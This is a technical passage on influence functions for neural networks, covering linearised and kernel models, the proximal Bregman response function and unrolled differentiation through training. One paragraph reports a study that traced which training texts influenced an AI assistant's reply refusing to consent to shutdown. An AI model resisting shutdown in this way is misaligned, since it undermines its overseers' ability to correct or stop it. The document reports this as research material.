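One reason to use the same coordinates as training is that gradient descent also depends on the units of the weights, so this choice at least measures step length as the optimiser does. Adam rescales the steps during training, which weakens this justification for most large models. Another option is to measure a move by how much it changes the model's outputs, as Dumont and colleagues do for generative models. The size of a move then does not depend on the coordinates. This measure cannot choose between solutions that differ only along a symmetry, because moves between them have length zero, but those solutions give the same outputs.

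### Linearising the network

Another repair replaces the network with its first-order expansion around some reference weights θ₀:

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The expansion is affine in the weights θ, though it is still a complicated function of the input x. A loss that is convex in the outputs is therefore also convex in θ. Adding a ridge penalty (γ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² makes the loss strongly convex, so its minimiser is unique.

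If θ₀ is the trained weights, the Hessian of the linear model's loss is G, so this also gives the damped Gauss-Newton formula. If θ₀ is the initial weights, the linear model approximates the whole of training, and closeness to the initial weights, rather than uniqueness, selects the solution. An investigator can then estimate the effect of retraining from scratch while taking the starting point into account.

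Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, took this second approach with very wide networks. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output, and they train only the weights into the hidden layer. The training loss is the squared error summed over the examples, plus a ridge penalty that keeps the weights near their initial values. Unlike damping, this penalty is part of training, so retraining without an example also includes it.

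Their calculation works with pairs of examples instead of weights. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of the output's gradients on those inputs, taken at the initial weights. As the hidden layer gets wider, the kernel settles to a fixed formula that doesn't depend on the random starting weights. Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k the list of kernel values between a test input and the training inputs, and y the list of targets. If the initial outputs are negligible, the trained linear model predicts

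kᵀ(K + γI)⁻¹y.

The matrix has one row per training example, however many weights the network has. Zhang and Zhang can therefore compute the exact effect of removing an example, using a standard shortcut for updating the inverse when a row and column are removed. Like Cook's method for linear regression, this requires no derivative at ε = 0.

They prove that the real network's predictions, and therefore the effects of removing an example, can be made as close as desired to those of the kernel model. The network must be wide enough, and the initial weights small enough. If κ is the scale of the initial weights, a the permitted difference and δ the permitted probability of failure, the width must be at least of the order of

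N⁸/(κ²a²δ⁴γ⁶).

The theorem allows γ up to √N. Even at that limit, N⁸/γ⁶ is about 3 × 10¹⁸ for 5,000 examples, and the other factors make the required width larger still. The theorem therefore establishes the correspondence only for networks too wide to build.

The experiments are better evidence. Zhang and Zhang trained networks with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden units to distinguish two classes of image, using 5,000 training images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the predicted and actual effects of the 40 most influential training images.

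| Hidden units | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

The widest MNIST network had about 63 million trained weights for 5,000 images, and the influence predictions were most accurate for that network. So having far more weights than data need not make influence estimates inaccurate, provided that training itself determines a unique solution and the network stays close to linear. However, the networks were shallow, and few models used in practice are trained with a penalty on distance from their initial weights.

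Zhang and Zhang then used the kernel model to find out when the classical formula fails. The formula uses the example's error in the model trained with it, whereas the true effect depends mainly on its error in the model trained without it. Apart from a usually small term, they show that the formula's relative error is at least

s/(s + γ),

where s is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If γ equals s, the formula misses at least half the effect, and as γ approaches zero it misses nearly all of it. This is the same failure as in the three-weight model with a small ridge penalty, and in both cases the relative error is essentially the example's leverage. Their bound matched the pattern of measured errors for penalties from 1/16 to 16.

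The error also varies with the example. Zhang and Zhang prove that, when the data fall into tight clusters and the penalty is strong enough, the classical formula has a smaller error bound for examples from more common clusters. When an unusual image is removed from the training set, few similar images remain to keep the model's prediction for it from changing. The formula may therefore most underestimate the influence of the examples an investigator most wants to find.

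### A dual form for linearisable models

Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, extend this approach to deeper networks and other convex losses. In the penalised linear model, the best weights equal the initial weights plus a weighted sum of the output gradients on the training examples. Any component outside the span of those gradients would increase the penalty without changing any training output. The model can therefore be described by one coefficient for each output on each training example, instead of one number per weight. Statisticians call this the dual form of the problem.

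Removing an example sets its own coefficients in the dual problem to zero, so only the changes in the other coefficients need to be solved for. One of Sun and Valaee's experiments linearised a network of about 2.9 million weights trained on 2,000 digits with ten outputs each. The dual problem has at most 20,000 unknowns, and fewer as more examples are removed.

They prove that the weight-space problem and the dual problem each have a unique minimiser, and that each minimiser determines the other. The proof assumes a convex loss, a positive penalty and linearly independent output gradients on the training examples. Linear independence requires at least as many weights as training outputs, so over-parameterisation helps here. The penalty alone makes the weight-space minimiser unique, and the independence condition ensures that the dual coefficients are unique too.

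Their formula also differs from the classical one by using the Hessian of the loss after the example is removed. This makes the result exact for a linear model with squared error, as Cook's leverage correction does. With other losses it is still an approximation, but it avoids the underestimate of high-leverage examples' influence that comes from including their own curvature in the Hessian.

In tests on linearised networks, Sun and Valaee removed between 10% and 90% of the data. The dual form was generally faster than the calculation in weight space and approximated the retrained model about as well. It also works for infinitely wide networks, which have no finite list of weights to differentiate. When they removed half the training data for these networks, they found the predicted changes at ten test images accurate.

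The method needs a matrix with one row for each output of each training example. For ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, that matrix would have 1.2 billion rows. The dual form therefore suits large models trained on small datasets, but not the pretraining of language models.

### When the linear model stands in for the real one

The linear model is a good substitute if training hardly changes the output gradients. Suppose the two-weight model starts training at (u, v) = (10, 0), where the gradient of the output is (0, 10). The linear model reaches an output of 1 by raising v to 0.1 and keeping u at 10. At (10, 0.1) the real output is also 1, and the gradient is (0.1, 10), almost unchanged.

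If training instead starts at (0.1, 0.1), the initial gradient is (0.1, 0.1). The linear model needs weights of about 5.05 each to reach an output of 1, but the real model's output at those weights is 25.5. Gradient descent on the real model stops at (1, 1), where the gradient is ten times larger. The linear model's response for each weight is 5, against 0.5 for the real model. Training reaches the target exactly from both starting points, but only the first solution can be analysed in advance from the initial gradients.

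A very wide network stays close to its linearisation during training, because small changes to its weights are enough to change the output a lot. A strong ridge penalty also keeps it close, by discouraging the weights from moving. Sun and Valaee tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained to distinguish 3s from 8s. A larger penalty kept the network closer to its linearisation and brought the influence estimates closer to the results of retraining, but it lowered test accuracy. At the smaller penalties that gave better accuracy, the estimates were unreliable. A developer who wants an accurate network therefore has little reason to use a penalty large enough for the theory to apply. Sun and Valaee suggest that fine-tuning may be an exception, because it often leaves the weights close to where they started, but they did not test this.

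Linearising around the trained weights is less demanding, since only the change caused by removing an example has to be small, but the resulting estimate is local. Grosse and colleagues expected their estimates for language models to miss effects such as the formation of complex circuits or a wholesale rearrangement of how a model represents its inputs. If a document helped to start such a change early in training, a linear model built at the final weights would start from the completed change and predict only what happens near those weights.

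## The proximal Bregman response function

Damping the Gauss-Newton matrix always produces an influence estimate, but that estimate often disagrees with leave-one-out retraining. Bae and colleagues identified the quantity it does approximate, which they called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the weights respond when one example counts for less while penalties keep the model's outputs and weights close to their current values. The damped Gauss-Newton estimate is the exact derivative of this response, even if the training loss has no unique minimiser or training did not reach a minimiser.

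### A penalty on changed predictions

Let θˢ be the weights at which training stopped. For one training example, let y be the model's output at some other weights θ, let yˢ be its output at θˢ, and let L(y) be the loss as a function of the output. The Bregman divergence between the two outputs is

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)·(y − yˢ).

D is the height of the loss at y above its tangent at yˢ. It is zero at y = yˢ, and it is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, because a convex function never drops below its tangents.

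When the loss is half the squared error, D is ½(y − yˢ)². Suppose the target is 3 and the model currently outputs 1. The ordinary loss is 2 and falls as the output moves towards 3, whereas the divergence is 0 and rises if the output moves in either direction, because the target has cancelled out. With cross-entropy, the correct label also cancels, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) between the model's current class probabilities and its new ones. Bae and colleagues compare this to training on soft targets, with the model's own predictions in place of the labels.

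The PBRF maps ε to the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − εℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where Dᵢ(θ) is the divergence between the outputs on example i at θ and at θˢ. The Bregman term, which comes first, discourages changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The term −εℓ(θ) is the same as in the classical perturbed loss and favours weights that do worse on the chosen example. The proximity term at the end is the damping penalty, and it chooses among weights that give the same training outputs.

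The Bregman term is included because most networks are not trained to convergence. If J still has a nonzero gradient at θˢ, minimising J − εℓ from there mostly continues the original training, and removing the example accounts for only a small part of the change in the weights. Bae and colleagues regard this extra training as a nuisance, and the Bregman term removes it because its gradient at θˢ is zero. In a model whose outputs are linear in the weights, the average divergence is the training loss minus its tangent plane at θˢ, so it has the same curvature as the training loss but no gradient at θˢ.

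### Why the current weights are the only minimiser

At ε = 0 only the Bregman and proximity terms are left. Neither can be negative, and both are zero at θˢ. At any other weights the proximity term is positive, even if every output is unchanged, so θˢ is the only global minimiser. This argument uses the convexity of the loss in the outputs, but it holds however many symmetries and flat directions the network has. It doesn't depend on the gradient of J, so it also holds for a half-trained network.

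By the chain rule, the Hessian of Dᵢ with respect to the weights at θˢ has two parts, as it does for the training loss. The first is AᵢᵀLᵢAᵢ, the contribution of example i to the Gauss-Newton matrix G. The second is the curvature of the outputs multiplied by the slope of Dᵢ with respect to the outputs. That slope is ∇L(y) − ∇L(yˢ), which is zero at θˢ, so the second part vanishes. Averaging over the examples gives G, and the proximity term adds λI, so the Hessian of the whole objective at θˢ is exactly G + λI.

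This matrix has no eigenvalue below λ, so it is invertible, and the implicit function theorem applies if the outputs and the loss have continuous second derivatives. (ReLU networks fail this condition at their corners.) Near θˢ there is then one smooth branch of solutions, and its derivative at ε = 0 is

(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(θˢ).

Bae and colleagues proved less than this. They assumed that the new objective was strongly convex with a unique solution, and they derived H + λI only for linear models, where H and G are the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the full argument for nonlinear networks in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and point out that the invertibility holds by construction.

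The proof also shows that G, until now only an approximation to H, is the exact curvature of the PBRF objective without its proximity term at the trained parameters. In the earlier model with outputs θ and θ², for example, G was 2.5 at the minimiser θ = 1, where the Hessian was 3.5. Without the proximity term, the PBRF objective for this model is the average of ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ² − 1)², whose second derivative at θ = 1 is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The response computed with G, which was 40% too large for retraining, is therefore correct for the PBRF.

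### Uniqueness away from ε = 0

The guarantee covers only ε = 0 and some unspecified range around it. When ε is positive, the term −εℓ(θ) can be negative and need not be convex, so the argument that θˢ is the only minimiser at ε = 0 no longer applies.

A model with one weight is enough to show the failure. Suppose it outputs θ² on one training example and θ on another, the target of the second is −2, and training stopped at θˢ = −1. (The first example's target doesn't matter, because it cancels.) With λ = 0.01, the objective for downweighting the second example is

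¼(θ² − 1)² + ¼(θ + 1)² − (ε/2)(θ + 2)² + 0.005(θ + 1)².

At ε = 0, the objective's only stationary point is −1, as the proof requires. At ε = 0.255, it has two equally deep minimisers, at about −0.863 and +0.863. At ε = ½, which removes the example completely, the minimiser near −1 has disappeared and the only one left is at about 1.185. The influence estimate is −0.80 because it extends the slope at ε = 0 and does not account for the jump.

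Removing half the training data is an extreme case. With a million examples, removing one takes ε only to 0.000001, and the solution usually stays on its original branch. It is more likely to leave that branch when researchers remove large groups of examples. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear estimate rose sharply as they raised the share of removed data from 10% to 90%.

### Five parts of the mismatch

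Bae and colleagues placed four intermediate solutions between retraining from scratch and the result of an influence calculation. Each differs from its neighbour in one respect, which splits the total mismatch into five parts.

| Solution | Starts from | Objective | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Initial weights | J − εℓ | – |
| Warm start | θˢ | J − εℓ | Warm-start gap |
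| Proximal warm start | θˢ | J − εℓ + proximity term | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | θˢ | Bregman term − εℓ + proximity term | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | θˢ | As above, with linear outputs and quadratic loss | Linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | θˢ | Approximate solution for (G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ | Solver error |

A "gap" is the difference between the correct solutions of two different problems, while an "error" is a failure to solve the given problem exactly. Only the linearisation and solver errors separate the influence-function estimate from the PBRF.

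The name "non-convergence gap" is a little too narrow, because replacing the loss with the divergence also discards the curvature of the outputs, which matters whenever a nonlinear model has errors left on its training data. For example, in the model with outputs θ and θ², training has converged at θ = 1, but the response to downweighting the second example, without damping, is 2/3.5, or 0.57, under the training loss and 2/2.5, or 0.8, under the Bregman term.

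For each model, they trained a base network, picked 20 training examples at random, and computed all six solutions for each deletion. Retraining from θˢ lasted half as long as the original training. The cold-start runs lasted one and a half times as long as the original training, so that total training matched, and they used the original batch order for the length of the base run. They computed the influence estimate with LiSSA, an iterative method. The sizes below are average distances between the networks' outputs on the training data.

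| Network and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

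The three gaps dominate in every row, although the proximity gap is tiny for the fully connected network. In the language model, which was trained for only ten passes over the data, the two errors make up about 5% of the total. For logistic regression with weight decay, where the loss is strongly convex and training converged, all five parts were zero to three decimal places.

Bae and colleagues then varied one setting at a time on a fully connected network. Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced every part. Widening the network reduced the linearisation error, which is consistent with wide networks behaving more like linear models. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth, whereas Basu and colleagues had reported a decline. Raising λ lowered the solver error by making the equations easier to solve, and lowered the linearisation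 error by keeping the solution close to θˢ. It also widened the proximity gap, so damping improves the match with the PBRF partly by moving the PBRF further from retraining.

### How closely the estimates match

Bae and colleagues also compared predicted and actual changes in test loss, because the sizes of the gaps don't directly show whether the estimates rank examples correctly. The table gives Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and three alternatives, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

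| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MLP) | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The contrast is large, but the retraining columns are noisy. With 20 unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation beyond ±0.44 occurs by chance about one time in twenty. The −0.55 for the fully connected network is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are negatively correlated with the retraining results, and the Spearman correlation for the same comparison is 0.01. LeNet's estimates also match the PBRF less closely by rank, with a Spearman correlation of 0.52.

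The choice of examples probably affects the correlation too. Koh and Liang's much higher warm-start correlation came from removing the images with the largest estimated influence. Most images picked at random have little effect on any given test loss, so variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing one. The low correlations may therefore be partly due to noise in the retraining, as well as a real difference between retraining and the PBRF.

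### Is the agreement built in?

The estimate is the derivative of the PBRF, so a close match for small ε follows from calculus. Removing one of 6,000 images takes ε to about 0.00017, and a smooth curve usually stays near its tangent over such a short distance. A correlation of 0.98 confirms that the solver works and that the curve is not unusually bent at that scale. It does not confirm that the PBRF is worth knowing, because many other objectives built to have the estimate as their derivative would also match it well.

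The choice of λ makes this problem worse, because every λ defines its own PBRF. In the earlier model, the curvature is 2 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second. Suppose the measurement has gradient (1, 1), example A has gradient (3, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). The influences of A and B are then 3/(2 + λ) and 1/(0.01 + λ). With λ = 0.01, B is more than thirty times as influential as A. With λ = 10, A is two and a half times as influential as B. Each ranking is correct for its own PBRF, so comparing estimates with PBRFs cannot show which λ to use. If λ is very large, the inverse is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature, would match its PBRF almost perfectly.

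One experiment avoids this circularity. Bae and colleagues continued training from θˢ twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and treated the difference between the results as the example's effect. This two-stage retraining uses the real training loss, with no Bregman term and no λ. For fully connected networks on four datasets, its Pearson correlations with the influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm starts and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. These estimates used the damped Hessian instead of G. So a good part of the mismatch with warm starts seems to come from extra training, and the estimates contain information about real losses. But the two-stage comparison begins at θˢ, so it cannot test the warm-start gap.

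Bae and colleagues defend the PBRF mainly by arguing that the usual applications of influence functions, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, don't depend on predicting the exact result of retraining. To test this, they gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set, then ranked all the images by self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an image on the loss for that same image. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with the 20% expected from random checking, and the influence estimates did similarly well.

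That result is useful for cleaning a dataset, but the test was easy. A mislabelled image usually has a large error and therefore a large gradient, so many scores that grow with the gradient would rank it highly. The only baseline was random checking.

The defence is weakest when the purpose is to learn what a model would be like if it had never seen an example. In the earlier model with three weights, removing the second example, which the model fits exactly, leaves the PBRF at the trained weights. Removing the example's loss cancels its divergence, and the proximity term rules out any other movement. The PBRF solves its own problem uniquely and correctly, but it assigns the example zero influence, even though retraining from a cold start without it changed the prediction on the test input.

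### The PBRF in language models

Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to estimate influence in four language models, the largest with 52 billion weights. They estimated the effect of adding a copy of a training sequence instead of removing one, which corresponds to ε = −1/N.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked its estimates against the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much compute. On small image and regression datasets, it minimised the PBRF objective to convergence and compared the result with estimates for 500 random training examples. On a language model with 810 million weights, it could only approximate the minimum, using many steps of Adam. With damping set to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer, the estimates that used curvature matched the PBRF better than plain gradient dot products did in every test. The paper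 did not run this check on its 52-billion-weight model, which is about 64 times as large as the 810-million-weight one, and it states that it did not examine how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of interest.

Their best-known example is a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew why they are leaving, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Under the PBRF interpretation, adjusting the finished model to fit the novel's scene slightly better, while changing its other predictions as little as possible, would make the refusal more probable, but this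 does not imply that a model trained without the novel would have consented.

An influence of 1 would mean that one extra copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues saw no influence that large in the eight cases whose distributions they plotted, and values above 0.1 were rare. These sizes also supported their conclusion that the replies drew on many sequences rather than one or a handful.

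They also found that influence fell almost to zero when key phrases related to the reply came before those related to the prompt. The PBRF is better suited to this finding than to claims about the origins of a model's behaviour, because the finding describes how a small update to the finished model would generalise. A researcher could test it by fine-tuning the model on one more document.

More recent work has used the scores for purposes that involve no retraining. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) study activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by shifting its internal activations as it runs. Existing methods shift the activations towards their average over a set of texts that express a concept. Dixon and colleagues give more weight to texts with a higher influence on that concept, which they calculate separately for each layer. They cite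 the PBRF to justify using G + λI on a network with no unique optimum. They report better results than earlier steering methods of the same type at suppressing toxic text, introducing a chosen object into the output and making answers more truthful.

The texts come from a separate collection that need not have been in the model's training data, so there may be no example to remove and retrain without. The PBRF still applies, because its objective can give extra weight to any example. Dixon and colleagues also rescale the scores within each layer, so only their relative sizes matter. Better steering is evidence that the ranking is useful, even if the predicted changes are all wrong by the same factor. The same paper cites other 2026 work that uses influence functions to alter a model's behaviour through its training data and to find malicious code.

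### Solver error after 2022

In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that better algorithms do help, although the small solver errors of 2022 had suggested they would add little. Their method, ASTRA, starts with the EK-FAC approximation to (G + λI)⁻¹ and corrects it over a few hundred iterations. It computes the same damped Gauss-Newton estimate, and so the derivative of the same PBRF, but more accurately.

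They evaluated the results with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which requires actual retraining. They trained models on 100 random halves of the dataset, repeated the training on each half with different random seeds, and averaged the outcomes. They summed the influence estimates for the examples in each half and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the averaged outcomes. For GPT-2, this required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

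ASTRA scored about 0.5 in many settings. On an image classifier with convolutional layers, for which EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions, the score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. The 0.6 came from estimates averaged over several trained models, so the better solver may not explain the whole increase. ASTRA still beat EK-FAC in most settings when each used a single model.

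These scores compare the estimates with retrained models rather than with PBRFs, and they are much better than the cold-start correlations of 2022. But the later test is more favourable, because replacing half the data has a far larger effect than deleting one random image, and averaging over seeds removes much of the noise from training.

The findings on solver error also conflict less than they seem to. Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 steps and adjusted its settings until it converged, whereas Wang and colleagues were correcting the approximations built into EK-FAC. The two groups also measured error differently. Bae and colleagues used the change in outputs on the training data, which is small for any error along a direction of low curvature. With squared-error loss, an error of 1 in the weights along a direction with curvature 0.0001 changes the training outputs by a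 root mean square of only about 0.01, but it changes a test output by 1 if that output has a slope of 1 along the same direction.

Wang and colleagues tested how much such directions matter on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. They projected the solution onto the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. The score was clearly worse when they kept only high-curvature directions. The score also kept rising after those directions had converged, as the solver made progress on the rest. This supports the earlier worry that methods that keep only the leading eigenvectors may discard much of the effect.

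Wang and colleagues show that stopping a standard iterative solver such as LiSSA early, after T steps of size α, has roughly the effect of adding 1/(αT) to the damping λ. With λ = 0.001 and α = 0.1, stopping after 1,000 steps gives an effective λ of about 0.011. The result is then close to the derivative of a different PBRF, with eleven times the intended penalty on moving the weights.

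## Differentiating through the training run

Damping, the pseudo-inverse and the PBRF all start from the finished weights, so they can miss what an example did earlier in training. Unrolled differentiation follows the example's effect through the training run. If we fix the initial weights, the order of the examples and every other random choice, training is a function from the weight given to each example to one set of final network weights. The final weights need not minimise anything, so the method needs neither the argmin in the first step of the classical derivation nor an inverse Hessian. If each training step is differentiable, the chain rule gives the derivative of the final weights with respect to each example's weight.

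### The recursion

Let θₜ be the weights after t steps and rₜ their derivative with respect to ε at ε = 0. One step of gradient descent on the perturbed loss, with learning rate η, is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η[∇J(θₜ) − ε∇ℓ(θₜ)].

Differentiating both sides with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)rₜ + η∇ℓ(θₜ),

where H is the Hessian at θₜ. The response starts at zero, because the initial weights do not depend on ε. At each step, the last term adds the direct effect of downweighting the example. The first term carries forward the displacement from earlier steps, which positive curvature shrinks and negative curvature enlarges.

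With stochastic gradient descent, H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and the last term appears only when the batch contains the example. For a batch of B examples, the term is then N/B times as large, so its average over random batches is still η∇ℓ.

One direction in weight space is enough to show how the response behaves. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1, a constant gradient of 1 and full batches.

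| Curvature | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | H⁻¹∇ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 9.5 | 63 | 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | undefined |
| −1 | 1.6 | 13,780 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | −1 |

With curvature 1, the response is 1 − 0.9ᵗ, which soon reaches the classical value. With curvature 0.01, it also approaches the classical value but is still more than a third short after 1,000 steps. In a flat direction, it grows by 0.1 at every step without limit, but it is finite after any finite run. The length of the run therefore limits the response, as damping did before, and the developer, rather than the investigator, determined that length when training the model.

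With curvature −1, the response is 1.1ᵗ − 1, which grows exponentially. The classical formula gives −1, which has the wrong sign. It describes how the loss maximum shifts, whereas training moves the parameter away from the maximum in the opposite direction.

### Where the response settles

If training goes on for long enough, the unrolled response often approaches the pseudo-inverse estimate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove this for SGD in their Theorem 2. Suppose a run approaches the set of local minimisers of the training loss. Under six assumptions, the weights and the response converge with probability 1 to the set of pairs

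(θ*, H⁺∇ℓ + n),

where θ* is a local minimiser, H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Hessian there, and n is some vector in the flat directions. The theorem does not determine n. It depends on the history of the run and may never settle.

The proof first treats the steps as infinitely small, which turns the recursion into the differential equation dr/dt = −Hr + ∇ℓ. Near the end of training, the gap between r and ∇ℓ/h along an eigenvector with curvature h shrinks exponentially, as in the first row of the table. In a flat direction, the response does not decay, so whatever has accumulated there remains. Mlodozeniec and colleagues then show that SGD gets closer to the same path as its learning rate falls.

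The first three assumptions, A1 to A3, are close to the usual ones for SGD. The derivatives of the loss must be smooth and bounded, the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and the weights and responses must stay bounded. The boundedness of the responses is proved only for the version with infinitely small steps. The other three assumptions are more specific to influence.

A4 requires ∇ℓ to have no component in the flat directions at any local minimiser. If ∇ℓ had such a component, every step would add to the response in that direction, as in the zero-curvature row. The circular trough with loss θ₁ violates this condition. Flat directions that come from a symmetry of the network satisfy it, because moving along them changes neither the training loss nor the example's loss.

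A5 requires the non-zero eigenvalues at all the minimisers to stay above some fixed positive number. This allows zero curvature but rules out arbitrarily small positive curvature, which would make the response arbitrarily large.

A6 requires gradient descent with infinitely small steps to converge uniformly when it starts near the minimisers, and fast enough that the remaining distance, integrated over time, is finite. Exponential convergence is fast enough, but the loss θ⁴ violates the condition because the weight shrinks only like one over the square root of time, which makes the integral infinite.

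None of the six assumptions requires convexity or a unique minimiser, so the theorem covers many more losses than the classical derivation does. But A5 is hard to check in a real network. Most eigenvalues of measured Hessians are close to zero. Even if a positive lower bound exists, a response along a direction with curvature 0.00001 would need about a million steps at a learning rate of 0.1 to get most of the way to its limit.

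The theorem also does not cover runs that end at a saddle point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge there, since an infinitesimal change in the loss can determine which way the weights leave the saddle. They do not prove this, but the exponential growth in the last row of the table is the same mechanism. This gap in the theorem matters in practice if, as Schioppa and colleagues believe, training usually ends at saddles.

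To test the theorem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained on UCI Concrete, a small regression dataset on concrete strength, and compared the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation with those predicted by influence functions. The correlation between the two rose to about 90% during training and was higher for smaller learning rates. The gradient of the measurement had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the undetermined vector n hardly affected the predictions. The correlation does not show whether either method's predictions match the results of retraining.

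### What the history can add

In other models, the flat part of the response can be the only part that matters. Suppose a model with two weights outputs θ₁ on one training example and θ₁(1 + θ₂) on another, and both targets are 0. Training starts at (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, 0) and takes very small steps. The model fits both examples whenever θ₁ = 0, whatever the value of θ₂, so the minimisers form a line.

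While θ₁ shrinks, the second example lowers θ₂, and training ends at about (0, −0.247). Without that example, θ₂ would never move, and training would end at (0, 0). Both examples have zero gradient at the final weights, so the influence function, the PBRF and a warm start all assign the second example no effect. The unrolled response is about 0.273 along θ₂. Multiplying this by ½, the example's weight in the loss, gives a predicted rise in θ₂ of 0.136 when the example is removed, a little over half of the true 0.247.

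Unrolling doesn't always recover the effect of a cold start. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, the flat part of the response is zero throughout training. In the earlier model with three weights, the unrolled response to the second example therefore tends to zero as training continues, and misses the jump that occurs under a cold start when the example's weight reaches zero.

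### How small changes drive two runs apart

In their 2023 paper, Schioppa and colleagues reached a more pessimistic view of the same derivative. Their Theorem 2 is the recursion written out as a sum. In the sign convention used here, the response after T steps is

r_T = Σ ηₜ∇ℓ(θₜ) − Σ ηₜHₜrₜ,

where the first sum covers the steps whose batch contains the example. They derived it partly to criticise TracIn, a popular method that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020. TracIn keeps only the first sum, so it treats a change at one step as having no effect on the gradients at later steps. In the single-direction example, TracIn would give 1 after 10 steps and 10 after 100, whatever the curvature.

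The second sum can make the response grow much faster than TracIn implies. Theorem 3 limits how far apart two runs can get if they share their initial weights and batches but one of them trains on the perturbed loss. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far. The distance between the two sets of weights is at most

CεS(1 + e^(2AS)).

Here Cε bounds how much the perturbation changes the gradient, and A bounds how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the weights move. For a run of fixed length, the bound is proportional to ε, as a first-order estimate requires, but the factor multiplying ε grows exponentially with the length of the run.

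The upper bound can be far larger than the actual change. If C and A are both 1, the bound after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 is about 4.9 billion times ε, while the parameters move by only about ε along a direction with constant curvature 1. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks behave more like the bound or the valley.

Schioppa and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of experiment, one with BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment, and one with a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They kept the batches and random states identical between runs. In the first, they continued training a partly trained model with 16 examples upweighted and measured its distance from a continuation without the upweighting. The distance grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

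For BERT, the exponential rate in the slower phase was between 30 and 130 and depended on ε. At a rate of 30, the distance doubles each time S rises by 0.023. The rate's dependence on ε suggests that the first-order estimate is inaccurate. If it were accurate, doubling ε would double the distance at every step and leave the rate unchanged.

The second experiment tested whether influence scores predict changes in the loss. Schioppa and colleagues computed the scores at a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), retrained from it with one of 32 training examples slightly downweighted, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation between the scores and the actual changes in loss was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed around zero. For the residual network, it was lower from the start and also declined.

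However, these scores came from a single checkpoint and were not updated as training continued. Even in a smooth problem where first-order estimates work well, ranking examples by the true response can give a different order after 1,000 steps than after 10. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scores from one checkpoint become less accurate as training continues, but weaker evidence against differentiating through the whole run.

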